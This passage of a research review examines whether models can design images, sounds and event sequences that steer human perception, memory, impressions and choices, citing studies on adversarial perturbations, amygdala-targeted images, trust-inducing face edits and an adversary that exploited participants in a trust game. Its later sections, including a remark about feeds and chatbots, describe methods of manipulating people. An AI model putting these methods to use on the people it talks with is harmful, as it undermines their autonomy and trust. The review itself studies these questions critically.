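| Natural low | Lowest predictions among 72,000 photographs | Lower (p = 0.002) |

The design method turned neutral photographs into images that raised amygdala activity. Judging by the published test statistic, the five image sets account for about a third of the variation in average response between images. But selecting natural photographs from a large collection worked about as well as designing images. Responses to the images designed for high activity did not differ significantly from responses to the best natural photographs (p = 0.87), and responses to those designed for low activity did not differ significantly from responses to the natural low ones.

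The images meant to raise amygdala activity mostly showed human faces with strong expressions, including smiles, open mouths and visible teeth. Those meant to lower it showed buildings, vehicles and other outdoor structures without people. The images also affected other parts of the brain. Across 378 brain regions, the designed and natural images meant to raise amygdala activity produced similar patterns of change from neutral, with a correlation of 0.82. Visual area V4 responded more to the designed images than to the natural ones, whether the goal was to raise or lower amygdala activity, perhaps because the designed images had bright colours and textures.

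Six participants is a small sample, and the main tests treated images rather than people as the units of analysis. The images also appeared in blocks of 14 from the same set. If a run of smiling faces changes how someone responds to the next face, the 65 measurements are not fully independent, and the p-values are too small.

Chen and colleagues suggest that models fitted to each person might achieve more than the averaged model. In the original eight people's data, they found that images optimised for one person's visual regions resembled one another more than they resembled images optimised for other people. For most people and regions, a separate encoding model also predicted higher responses to the designed images than to the best photographs. But when the team measured responses in the amygdala, the designed images had no such advantage. In earlier work by the same group, tailored images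 drew stronger responses than images designed for people in general, but only in some higher visual regions.

### From activity to feeling and behaviour

During the scans, participants looked at a dot and pressed a button when a picture repeated. Chen and colleagues do not report asking how the images made people feel, whether they wanted to see more of them, or whether the images changed any decision. A stronger amygdala signal could accompany pleasure, unease or just the sight of a face, and these can't be distinguished from the signal alone. Since the most effective images were largely of expressive faces, the cautious interpretation is that the researchers had found a reliable way to show people images that the amygdala responds to.

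The hope of influencing mood with images goes back to the first monkey studies. According to Medical Xpress (2019), Bashivan thought that images might one day help treat mood disorders such as depression if researchers had a good model of the neurons involved. The amygdala study falls well short of such a model. Its voxels were so noisy that the team predicted only each side's average response, which cannot distinguish between groups of neurons with different functions.

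The 2025 monkey experiments also didn't test what the animals perceived. Gaziv and colleagues describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible, but they judged this by looking at the pictures themselves. If they are right, a large shift in IT activity can leave the apparent content of a picture unchanged. They suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to much the same percept. If so, a perturbation might reach areas that IT feeds into, such as the amygdala or the prefrontal cortex, without the viewer noticing, though they call this speculative. A more mundane explanation is that about ten sites in a region of roughly 10 million neurons are too few to affect perception. Activity along the chosen direction may have changed a lot while most of IT responded much as it would have to the original picture.

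Changing activity in high-level visual cortex can change behaviour. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) reports that model-planned electrical stimulation altered the perceptual choices of two macaques. But an electrode directly activates the neurons around it, whereas an image passes through the whole visual system and changes the input to every other neuron too. To show that images can also change behaviour by driving these neurons, an experiment would have to measure neurons and choices together, using pictures whose visible content stays the same.

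## Why would brains and artificial networks respond to the same perturbations?

The most likely reason is that people and networks have both learned from views of the same world, and both pick up faint patterns that go with particular kinds of object. A second explanation is that any classifier that sometimes makes mistakes will make some of them on images very close to ordinary pictures. This geometric argument can explain why small changes to a picture can fool a classifier, but not why the same changes push people and networks toward the same answer. A third explanation is that image networks are built somewhat like the visual system, but the evidence on architecture is mostly against it.

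### Learning from wrongly labelled pictures

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label across natural pictures:

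E[y · f(x)] > 0

Here E means the average. A feature is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for every picture:

E[min over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + d)] > 0

Non-robust features help a network classify images, but small perturbations can make them misleading. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, so it learns both robust and non-robust ones. On this account, an adversarial perturbation gives a picture of a frog the non-robust features of a truck, and the association the network has learned between those features and trucks is usually correct.

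Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea in four steps.

1. They took each training picture, say of a frog, and picked a target class, such as truck.
2. They perturbed the picture slightly until a standard network classified it as a truck.
3. They labelled the result "truck" and added it to a new training set.
4. They trained a fresh network on the new set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

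To a person, the photographs in the new training set look mislabelled. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, training on this set would not help a network classify real pictures.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal photographs from a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with a random target for each picture | 63.3% | 87.9% |
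| Perturbed, with the same target for every picture of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence. If every frog in the training set is labeled "truck", a network that learns what frogs look like will call real frogs trucks and do worse than guessing. The network in that row got 43.7 percent right, so it must have learned a good deal from the perturbations.

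Two objections limit the result without overturning it. Gabriel Goh found that the random-target pictures contain a little robust information about the new label, which accounts for a small part of the accuracy. This matters less for the last row, where the visible content points to the wrong label. Preetum Nakkiran built perturbations that fool one network but that another network learns nothing from, so some adversarial examples have a different cause. However, his perturbations also do not transfer, and transfer is what matters for people. Consistent with this, Ilyas and colleagues found that, of five network designs, those that learned most from perturbations made with a ResNet-50 were also fooled most often by such perturbations.

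None of this involved human participants, and Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may lack the visual acuity to recognise these features, or may be unable to grasp fine patterns spread across a whole picture. The theory can explain the small bias in human choices only if we also assume that people are weakly sensitive to some of these patterns.

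### Why mistakes lie close to ordinary pictures

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a more familiar weakness. Image classifiers make mistakes on pictures with random noise. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, and *μ* the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. For a linear classifier, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest mistake is

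distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The number of pixel values, *n*, does not appear in this formula, but the typical length of the noise is σ√n, which grows with it. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so noise with a σ of 0.1 has a length of about 5.54. If the classifier gets 1 percent of these noisy copies wrong, its nearest mistake is only 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer. As in the three-pixel example, random changes mostly cancel.

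Real networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found mistakes at roughly the distances the formula predicts. They added noise of length 31.4 to copies of a panda photograph, and an ImageNet network classified 0.1 percent of them as "miniature poodle". Given that error rate, the formula predicts that the nearest image misclassified as a poodle is 0.246 from the original photograph. A gradient search found one at 0.189.

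Part of the argument holds for any classifier. Suppose random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to copies of a picture, and the classifier misreads a fraction μ of them, where μ is less than half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an image the classifier misreads, whatever shape the region of mistakes has. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. As a hypothetical example, if a person misreads 1 percent of the copies when σ is 0.2, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, at least half of the copies are within 0.47 of an image that the person misreads. Spread evenly over a colour picture 224 pixels square, that distance is a change of less than a third of one brightness level, out of 256, in each colour value.

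The theorem does not imply that people are this fragile, because it assumes a fixed rule that always gives the same picture the same answer, and many human errors are lapses that would not recur. It also covers only noisy pictures. For clean ones, Ford and colleagues measured the relationship in networks but did not prove it.

Veerabadran and colleagues point out that even if small changes to an image can cause people to make mistakes, these need not be the mistakes that networks make. Two unrelated directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/388. A perturbation aimed at a network would therefore move an unrelated classifier about 0.3 percent as far as one aimed at that classifier, and would be as likely to push it away from the target class as toward it. Geometry alone gives no reason to expect a consistent bias in human choices.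 Something would have to align the directions, and shared statistics could do so.

A newer geometric account helps to explain why the human effect is so weak. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates the dimensionality of the set of pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class, which is roughly the number of independent ways a picture can vary and stay in the set. The estimate is orders of magnitude higher than for natural images that people see as belonging to the class. Most pictures that a network classifies as cats would then not look at all catlike to a person. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers an alternative to the account by Ilyas and colleagues. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another. If that interference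 is the main cause of adversarial examples, it is harder to explain why the same perturbations affect people, unless brains and networks happen to arrange their features in similar ways.

### Does a brain-like design matter?

Convolutional networks use small local filters, a design borrowed from the visual system. Self-attention networks, which come from language processing, divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other, quite unlike the visual system. If a shared design explained why people are susceptible to the perturbations, they should respond more to those made with convolutional networks than to those made with self-attention networks.

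Veerabadran and colleagues tested this in their Experiment 5. They trained a convolutional network and a self-attention network on the same data, and the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (86.3 and 86.6 percent, respectively). They then showed 396 people two copies of a photograph, each perturbed toward the same class by a different network, with an epsilon of 16. When asked which copy looked more like that class, people chose the self-attention copy about 60 to 63 percent of the time. Cohen's d was 0.91, a large effect by the standards of this research.

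The researchers think shape explains the shared response. Their self-attention network relied more on shape relative to texture than their convolutional network did (shape-bias scores of 46.9 and 41.7 percent). Its perturbations also tended to follow the edges of objects, and an automatic edge detector found more edges in them than in the convolutional network's (d = 0.68). People tended to prefer whichever copy had the stronger edges in its perturbation, but the correlation was only 0.16, so edge strength accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in people's preferences between pairs.

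When the same two networks supplied the perturbations for the rerun of Experiment 4, the scores were 52.5 percent for self-attention and 51.5 percent for the convolutional network, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.062). For scores that close, the standard model of forced choices predicts about 51 percent in a direct comparison, but the direct comparison gave 60 percent or more. A difference in perturbation size might explain part of this discrepancy.

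Alternatively, people in Experiment 5 may simply have preferred the copy with more visible structure. Both copies were aimed at the same class, so, unlike in Experiment 4, the question never changed in a way that would expose this preference. Veerabadran and colleagues ruled out differences in brightness and contrast, but not this preference. Experiment 5 is good evidence that people do not favour the more brain-like design, but weaker evidence that self-attention networks process images more as people do.

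The "wormhole" experiments also count against the architecture explanation. Their guide models shared one design and differed only in training, yet the models' effects on people ranged from almost none to very large. At least within this range of designs, what a network learns to rely on matters more than its architecture. Researchers could test the shared-statistics explanation directly by training one design on two sets of pictures with different regularities and comparing the effects on people.

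### Removing a network's quirks

A perturbation computed on one network contains both patterns that other networks also use and noise specific to that network. Attacking an ensemble reduces the noise. Suppose the shared patterns are a tenth as strong as the noise in each perturbation. If the noise is independent across networks, averaging the perturbations from 270 networks shrinks it by a factor of √270, or about 16, which leaves the shared patterns about 1.6 times as strong as the remaining noise.

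In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged perturbations across 270 networks and ten slightly noisy copies of each picture. They then showed people the averaged perturbation without the photograph and asked which of 20 classes it belonged to. People got 80.7 percent right, where guessing would give 5 percent. Each person judged 50 perturbations, and the researchers dropped the best and worst scores in each group of twelve.

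But people were naming the original object, and these attacks had no target class; they only had to make the answer wrong. The averaged perturbation was roughly a negative of the object, so adding it to the picture lowers the object's contrast. Attacks with a target class gave subtler results. A Siamese cat pushed toward "tiger" gained orange fur and bolder stripes, and a hen pushed toward "cock" gained a larger, redder crest. Menn and colleagues deliberately chose such close pairs. Networks turn a car into a snake in many different ways, which cancel out when averaged, so a larger ensemble may not help much when the target is far from the original.

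Menn and colleagues also use their finding to reinterpret the experiment with mislabelled pictures. If perturbations contain recognisable traces of the target, the new network may have learned partly from those traces. Non-robust features would then be more recognisable to people than Ilyas and colleagues supposed, which would help explain the small effect on humans.

Working at many image scales has a similar effect to averaging. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) write the perturbation as a sum of layers with resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels, each stretched to full size, and optimise all the layers together. Each value in the 8 × 8 layer controls a block of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If small gradients at those pixels all point the same way, their sum is 784 times the gradient at one pixel, compared with only about 28 times if their directions are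 random. Coarse layers therefore favour broad, coherent changes over pixel noise.

To show what each part of their method adds, Fort and Lakshminarayanan optimise a picture to match a text description of the University of Cambridge, using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Optimising pixels alone gives noise. Adding random pixel noise during the search brings out a hint of structure, and randomly shifting the picture as well produces the shapes of buildings. Including all the resolutions as well gives a readable picture. They used the same method with seven ImageNet classifiers at once to make pictures of single classes.

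In later work, the extra networks mattered least. Fort and Whitaker (2025) report in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* that three CLIP models gave only marginally better pictures than one, and that without the coarse layers, the result was incoherent even with shifts, noise and three models. Three models are far fewer than 270, so this doesn't contradict Menn and colleagues, but it suggests that a designer with only one network could make largely coherent pictures by using many scales.

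Robustified networks remove the quirks during training. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simple case with two classes whose features follow bell curves. An ordinary classifier weights each feature by its class average divided by its variance. Adversarial training replaces the variance *v* with

v/2 + k + √(kv + v²/4)

where *k* grows with the size of the perturbations used in training. The table applies this to an invented example with a *k* of 0.5. Cats score above zero and dogs below.

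| | Coarse feature | Fine feature |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages | +1 and −1 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weight after ordinary training | 1 | 10 |
| Weight after adversarial training | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Change made by an attack of length 0.5 on the ordinary classifier | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Change made by an attack of length 0.5 on the robustified classifier | 0.48 | 0.15 |

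The coarse and fine features separate cats from dogs equally well, but the ordinary classifier gives the fine feature ten times as much weight, so an attacker puts almost all of the change into it. Someone who notices only the coarse feature barely sees the change. After adversarial training, the attacker puts most of the change into the coarse feature, and the direction of the change is much closer to the direction from the average dog to the average cat.

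A network's perturbations can look meaningful to people even when the network is easy to fool. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had hypothesized that meaningful-looking perturbations imply a robust network. To support this, they built a classifier that takes in several resolutions of an image at once and combines the answers of its own layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, then attacked it with better methods. Its accuracy under attack fell from 62 to 11 percent on CIFAR-10, and from 48 to 14 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Gradient masking had inflated the earlier figures. The classifier's perturbations still often looked like their targets.

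The multi-scale pictures are also weaker evidence about people than the "wormhole" experiments. Fort and Lakshminarayanan judged the pictures by eye and showed eight to two AI models, Gemini Advanced and GPT-4, which named them all. Some of the changes to photographs were large, up to 128 of the 255 brightness levels. One turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, which is closer to editing the picture than to deceiving the viewer.

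### What still separates people from networks

Even at an epsilon of 2, perturbations influenced a network outside the ensemble far more than they did people. The attackers could not access that network's gradients either, so the lack of access to a brain's gradients cannot fully explain the gap. Veerabadran and colleagues list several other differences.

One difference between people and artificial networks is that networks learn mostly from still photographs, while people move around objects and see them from many sides, at many distances and in changing light. A pattern that depends on the exact alignment of pixels would be little use to someone whose view keeps shifting. Networks are harder to fool when they represent depth, separate objects from their background, or are trained on more pictures.

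People also use vision for much more than naming things. Veerabadran and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained on several tasks at once better resist attacks on any one of them. A finding by Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggests how this might work. When they perturbed a picture of one object so that a network named another, the middle layers still carried the features of the original, and the target class appeared only in the last few layers. A brain that also uses its middle stages for other tasks would still have evidence of the original object.

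Most image networks lack recurrent connections, which run backward or sideways between neurons and are common in the visual cortex. Some networks that have them resist attacks better. But people still showed a small bias when they had unlimited time to look, so recurrence does not remove the effect entirely.

All of this evidence comes from making networks more robust, and a change that protects a network may not be what protects people. For example, Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that the eye's constant small movements make human vision more robust by showing it many shifted versions of an image. These movements shift the image by 2 to 100 arcminutes, while the centre of the eye can resolve details of about 1 arcminute. But the classifier they built on this idea is the one that Zhang and colleagues largely defeated.

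The difference that matters most to an attacker is how hard it is to find out which changes to a picture will affect the response. For a network, one gradient calculation covers all 150,528 of the picture's values. Getting the same information from a person by changing one value at a time, with one two-second judgement for each, would take about 84 hours for a single step of the search. Single judgements are also far too noisy to be useful, so attackers have to use a network as a substitute. Fort and Lakshminarayanan argue that networks and people agree on most pictures but not all, and that an attacker can seek out the pictures on which they disagree. A perturbation found there changes the network's response but not the person's. The published effects on human choices therefore come from perturbations aimed at networks, and nobody has measured how much stronger a perturbation computed from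 a person's own visual system would be.

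## Does the effect reach hearing, liking, trusting and choosing?

The experiments on adversarial perturbations mostly measured which object people said a picture showed. A super-stimulus would have to work on other responses, such as liking, trusting or choosing. Researchers have used models of how people respond to shift some of these too, sometimes by more than the few percentage points that subtle perturbations produce. But they did so by making changes that people could see or hear, or by controlling the rewards and events that participants encountered, and the effect of subtle perturbations on these responses remains largely untested.

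Responses such as liking and trusting may be easier to shift than the naming of objects, because a clear photograph leaves little doubt about what an object is but can't settle whether a stranger is trustworthy. However, people also disagree more about these judgments, so a model of the average person predicts each individual less well. For this reason, *Face evaluation*, a paper on how people judge faces, argues that researchers need models of single participants.

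### Hearing the wrong words

Guan and Valiant (2019), in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, asked how much everyday speech the McGurk effect could make people mishear. In this effect, seeing a speaker's lip movements changes the sound a listener hears. If the sound is "baa" and the lips form "vaa", people may hear "vaa" or "gaa", even when they know about the illusion. The researchers changed only the video.

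Their model of human hearing was little more than a table. They dubbed speech sounds over video of a speaker mouthing other sounds, and ten people reported what they heard. It was hard to change which vowel people heard, but they misheard ten consonants when the video showed the right lip movement.

The researchers then drew 200 words from the 10,000 most common in a large collection of novels, favouring frequent words. Of these, 147 contained a vulnerable sound, and the researchers filmed the speaker mouthing an altered version of each. Twenty new people watched the videos for half of the words and only listened to the other half. They got 24.8 percent of the words wrong with the video and 10.0 percent without it. If the other 53 words are immune, the video raises the error rate across all 200 by an average of about 11 percentage points.

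Whole sentences are a more realistic test. Guan and Valiant picked about 30 short sentences from *Little Women* that they expected to be vulnerable and showed them to 1,306 people online, excluding 112 for unrelated answers. Each video played once. People misheard 32.8 percent of the sentences with the false lip movements and 13.4 percent with the original video. For 23 sentences, the error rate rose by more than 10 percentage points. The paper gives the number of sentences originally sampled as both 200 and 300, so those 23 are either 11.5 or 7.7 percent of the sample.

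An attacker could partly predict which words would work. A regression estimated the effect using only which vulnerable sounds a word contains and whether they come at its start, middle or end. On words left out of the fitting, its predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with the measured effect. Where it predicted a rise in errors of more than 30 points, the average rise was 50 points. For sentences the correlation was only 0.33, probably because listeners use context to repair what they mishear.

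The dubbing made people mishear, but it did not make them hear a message the researchers had chosen. One listener heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates", and another heard "I can't spare sink". Guan and Valiant say that their videos are not strictly the human counterpart of adversarial examples, because speech dubbed over the wrong lips does not closely resemble any ordinary input.

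Guan and Valiant tried changing the sound itself on a much smaller scale. In 2018, a recording became famous because about half of listeners heard "Laurel" and the other half "Yanny". To find similar cases, they searched 5,000 words for those with a similar balance of high and low frequencies and had a computer speak the best 50. They then filtered and slowed the recordings and picked the five most promising by ear. Of 15 people who heard one of these clips, five heard "worlds", four heard something like "yikes", and six heard "nights" or "lights". Guan and Valiant doubt that the method would work for most words. The change is also easy to hear, because the speech is slowed by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9.

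### Memorable and pleasing pictures

Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, used a model of human memory to make pictures that people remember better. A generator, here a network called BigGAN, turns a list of random numbers *z* into a realistic picture G(z). An assessor, MemNet, predicts how memorable a picture is and gives it a score A. The researchers looked for a single direction *θ* such that moving any list *z* by αθ would raise the score by α. They did this by minimising the average of

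[A(G(z + αθ)) − (A(G(z)) + α)]²

over many random lists and values of α. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, the change to the pixels has no size limit, and the generator keeps the result looking like a photograph.

Participants played an online memory game with the pictures. Each picture appeared for 0.6 seconds, and participants pressed a key when they saw one again, 34 to 139 pictures later. The test set had 1,500 starting pictures and five versions of each, with α from −0.2 to 0.2. Each participant saw at most one version of any starting picture, and each value of α received about 4,740 responses.

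Recognition rose with every step of α. The fitted slope was 1.92 in log odds per unit of α, so the odds of recognising a picture roughly doubled between the least and most memorable versions. If people recognised 60 percent of the unaltered pictures, a figure invented for illustration, they would recognise about 51 percent of the least memorable versions and 69 percent of the most memorable. The effect is substantial on average but does little to predict any single response. The fitted model's predicted chance of recognition was, on average, only 7.4 percentage points higher for pictures that people recognised than for those they missed. (The paper's text attributes a rise of 0.19 in log odds to a step of 0.01 in α, but the slope implies a step of 0.1.)

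The changes were easy to see when the versions were side by side. The more memorable pictures tended to show a larger, more central object with a simpler background and brighter colours, and the dogs often had more expressive eyes. In a separate test, people's success at telling the generated pictures from real photographs did not depend reliably on α, which suggests that the changes did not make the pictures look more artificial.

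The evidence on liking is weaker. Goetschalckx and colleagues applied the same method to aesthetic appeal and emotional valence (how pleasant a picture feels) by replacing MemNet with networks that predict those qualities. But the effect they confirmed in people was on memory. They used the memory game even for pictures altered to look more beautiful, and that game doesn't measure whether people like a picture.

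Later methods do better mainly on scores from such predictors. *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties* (2022) reports a steeper rise than *GANalyze* for every property it compared, with slopes of 1.017 against 0.28 for valence and 0.615 against 0.268 for aesthetics. Those slopes appear to come from predicted scores, and a search can raise a predicted score without a matching change in people, as the work on neurons showed.

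*CogBlender* (Dang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to modern text-to-image systems. The user enters a description, such as "a valley", and desired scores between 0 and 1 for valence, arousal (the intensity of the emotion), dominance (how far viewers feel in control) and memorability. A language model rewrites the description for each combination of extreme scores. The method then blends the drawing steps for these rewritten descriptions, giving more weight to descriptions whose scores are closer to the desired ones.

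Dang and colleagues also ran a user study, but their main numerical comparison uses networks that predict human ratings. In the test of valence (pleasantness) and arousal, the average gap between desired and predicted scores was 0.257 for valence and 0.299 for arousal, slightly better than with ordinary prompting. These errors are large. The desired scores were evenly spread over 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so a system that always produced pictures scoring 0.5 would have had an average error of 0.30. When the researchers added dominance and used only the scores 0, 0.5 and 1, the same system would have had an average error of 0.33, and the method's errors were 0.304 for valence, 0.347 for arousal and 0.354 for dominance. By this measure, the method had little control over anything except valence, though the predictors may be partly responsible, since one that rarely gives extreme scores would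 hide real changes.

### Faces that make a chosen impression

The strongest evidence on trust comes from visible changes to faces. For *Deep models of superficial face judgments* (2022), Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues collected just over a million ratings of 1,004 computer-generated faces. At least 30 people used a slider to rate each face on each of 34 attributes, from age and hair colour to "trustworthy" and "electable".

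A generator had made every face from a list of 512 numbers, *z*. The researchers fitted a formula for each attribute that predicts the average rating from those numbers:

rating = w₀ + w · z

For most attributes, this explained between half and almost four-fifths of the variation in average ratings. To make a face look more trustworthy, they added a multiple of *w* to its list of numbers and had the generator draw the result. They could also alter an ordinary photograph this way by first finding a list from which the generator could reproduce it.

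Some impressions tend to move together. In these ratings, "dominant" and "trustworthy" had a correlation of −0.81, so a face altered to look more trustworthy will usually look less dominant too. If *s* is the direction for one attribute and *t* the direction for another, a designer can remove the overlap by using

s − t (s · t) / ‖t‖²

which changes the predicted rating for the first attribute and leaves the second where it was. Peterson and colleagues show example faces made this way, but their experiments with people tested one attribute at a time.

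They ran 20 of these experiments, all preregistered, with 1,000 participants in total. Each tested one of ten attributes on either generated faces or real photographs. Participants rated 50 faces in three versions, which the model had set to the average rating and to half a standard deviation below and above it. If ratings follow a bell curve, the lowest and highest versions would fall at the 31st and 69th percentiles. Ratings rose as intended in 19 of the 20, including both experiments on trustworthiness. The exception was "familiar" on real photographs, an attribute the researchers had included because the model predicted it poorly.

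This meets several of the conditions that were hard to meet in the object experiments. The real photographs came from a standard collection, the impression moved in a chosen direction, and participants gave their own judgement instead of guessing a machine's. But the changes were visible. Faces altered to look trustworthy smiled more, had a different gaze and shape, and looked more feminine. Making faces look smarter sometimes added glasses. A skilled portrait photographer knows many of these cues, and the model's main advantage is that it can apply them quickly to any face.

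The experiments also measured only impressions. Peterson and colleagues cite evidence that first impressions of faces affect elections and prison sentences, but their own participants rated faces with a slider and never had to act on those ratings, for example by lending someone money. Most participants were white Americans, and the generator produced too few Black faces, so the model may work less well for other viewers and faces.

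A persuader can use the model to choose among existing photographs without altering them. In Chicago Booth's *Looking for a Trustworthy Face?*, Uddenberg suggests that a wedding photographer could use it to pick, from 100 pictures of a couple, those that give the right impression. A campaign could choose a candidate's portrait the same way. As with the images chosen to activate the amygdala, selecting from a large enough collection may achieve much of what designing an image can, and it leaves no edit to detect.

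### Can a subtle perturbation make someone look trustworthy?

Veerabadran and colleagues' perturbations could make a politician's photograph look slightly more cat-like to people. They asked whether an attack could instead make the politician seem more trustworthy, but did not test it. None of the experiments on subtle perturbations described so far measured judgments of trustworthiness or any other character trait. The *‘adversarial examples (human)’ directory*, an online reading list with entries up to 2026, does not include such a test either, but it has only 13 entries, so this is weak evidence that none exists.

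Peterson and colleagues warn that changes made with their model may be hard to detect if they are subtle enough. They did not measure whether people noticed the changes, or how small a change could be and still work. A change can be subtle because its pattern looks like noise, as in the paired-image experiments, or because the viewer has never seen the original and so doesn't notice a visible edit. Someone who sees a stranger with slightly upturned lips, for example, has no reason to think that a computer moved them. Peterson and colleagues' result bears on this second kind of subtlety, while Veerabadran and colleagues' question is about the first.

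An unnoticed edit is probably the more practical way to mislead people about a face. It can change the features people already rely on by as much as looks natural, whereas a perturbation limited to a few brightness levels can convey only a trace of a smile. The perturbation would still be worth testing. Researchers could repeat the paired-image experiment that used two targets, using portraits, and "trustworthy" and "smart" instead of "cat" and "truck". These two attributes would suit the experiment because they were almost uncorrelated in Peterson and colleagues' ratings (0.02).

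A positive result for trustworthiness would need careful interpretation. When a picture of a frog is perturbed toward "dog", we can check whether it still shows a frog. There is no similar check for an impression of trustworthiness, because if people find the altered face more trustworthy, it does look more trustworthy. They may be wrong about the person, but they could make the same mistake with an unaltered photograph.

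### An adversary trained against a model of choice

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, came closest to attacking people the way one attacks a neural network. They fitted a network to people's choices, trained an adversary against that network, and then used the adversary on new participants.

1. People play a simple game under ordinary conditions, and the researchers record every choice.
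2. They fit a small recurrent network, the learner model, to the records. It carries forward a running summary of what has happened so far and predicts the probability of each possible next action.
3. They fix the learner model's weights and train the adversary by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score. The adversary decides what the learner model experiences and scores whenever the model acts as the researchers want.
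4. New people play against the trained adversary. In two of the three games, the learner model follows each person's choices and passes its running summary to the adversary, which decides what happens next.

The learner model plays the same role as a guide model does for images. Training took up to a million steps, far more than anyone could run on people. Each game also had a rule that kept the adversary from succeeding trivially.

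| Game | What the adversary controlled | Limit on the adversary | People used to fit the learner model | New participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | Which squares would pay on each trial | Exactly 25 rewards for each square | 484 | 157 | People chose the target square 70% of the time |
| Pressing a key for one shape but not another | The order of the shapes | Same number of each shape | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
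| Trust game, selfish adversary | The share of money repaid in each round | Five repayment levels | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more than a random or fair one |
| Trust game, fair adversary | The same | The same | 232 | 155 | Smallest gap between the two players' earnings |

In the first game, participants picked the left or right square and saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The adversary's goal was to make them favour one square, the target, although both squares were assigned the same number of rewards. In simulations, it usually placed rewards on the target when the learner model predicted that the player would choose it. It placed rewards on the other square when the model predicted that the player would not collect them. For example, some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other square without success, so the adversary placed a reward on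 the other square just as they returned to the target.

The 70 percent is a large bias, but participants were not obviously foolish to show it. As far as they could tell, the target square gave rewards more often. The adversary had arranged what they saw so that an ordinary way of learning from experience led to the wrong conclusion about the two squares. The bias did not necessarily reduce their winnings, since the adversary's aim was to steer their choices.

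Dezfouli and colleagues compared the result with an even split, not with a simple schedule written by hand, such as delivering the target's rewards early. It is therefore unclear how much of the bias required a trained adversary. They did show that an adversary works less well against a learner it wasn't trained on. They trained a second adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. It drew 73.4 percent of Q-learning's choices to the target, but only 58.1 percent of the choices made by the learner model fitted to people. The adversary trained on that model drew just 55.2 percent of Q-learning's choices to the target.

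In the second game, participants saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common one, which made up 90 percent of trials, and hold back for the rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and couldn't see how the participant was doing. It put more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people in the earlier data had made more mistakes on them. Errors rose by about a quarter, from 9.5 to 11.7, which is only about two extra mistakes in 350 trials. The researchers collected the two sets of data at different times, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

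The third game was the only one in which the adversary could gain at the participant's expense. In each of ten rounds, the participant received 20 units, worth a cent each, and decided how many to send to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the adversary returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the tripled amount. Participants needed a third of it back to break even, so at 25 percent they lost a quarter of what they had sent.

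The selfish adversary first built trust and then exploited it. It began with high repayments, up to 75 percent if the participant had sent very little, cut them sharply as the game went on, and paid nothing back in the last round. It earned significantly more than a player who chose repayments at random, but this doesn't show how much of the gain came from influencing participants. A random player returns half on average, so anyone who returns less will earn more from the same investments. To isolate that influence, the study needed a comparison player that returned the same overall share in a random order.

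The researchers trained the fair adversary with the same method but rewarded it for ending the game with equal earnings. It made generous early repayments to encourage larger investments, because no repayment can even out a round in which someone sends fewer than 5 of their 20 units. Its success shows that the method can serve either purpose, depending on what its designers reward.

In the game with two squares, the adversary did somewhat better in simulation (76.4 percent) than against people (70 percent), and there was a similar shortfall in the trust game. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those whose choices they had modelled. They also warn that an adversary can push a learner model into situations that never arose in ordinary play, where the model predicts poorly. To limit this problem, they kept their networks very small, with at most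 ten units.

The adversary worked by controlling what followed each choice, or the order of events, over many rounds, without hiding a signal in anything the participants saw. A feed or chatbot that people return to every day may allow a good deal of this control, while a single picture allows none.

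## Do these findings make AI-generated super-stimuli likely?

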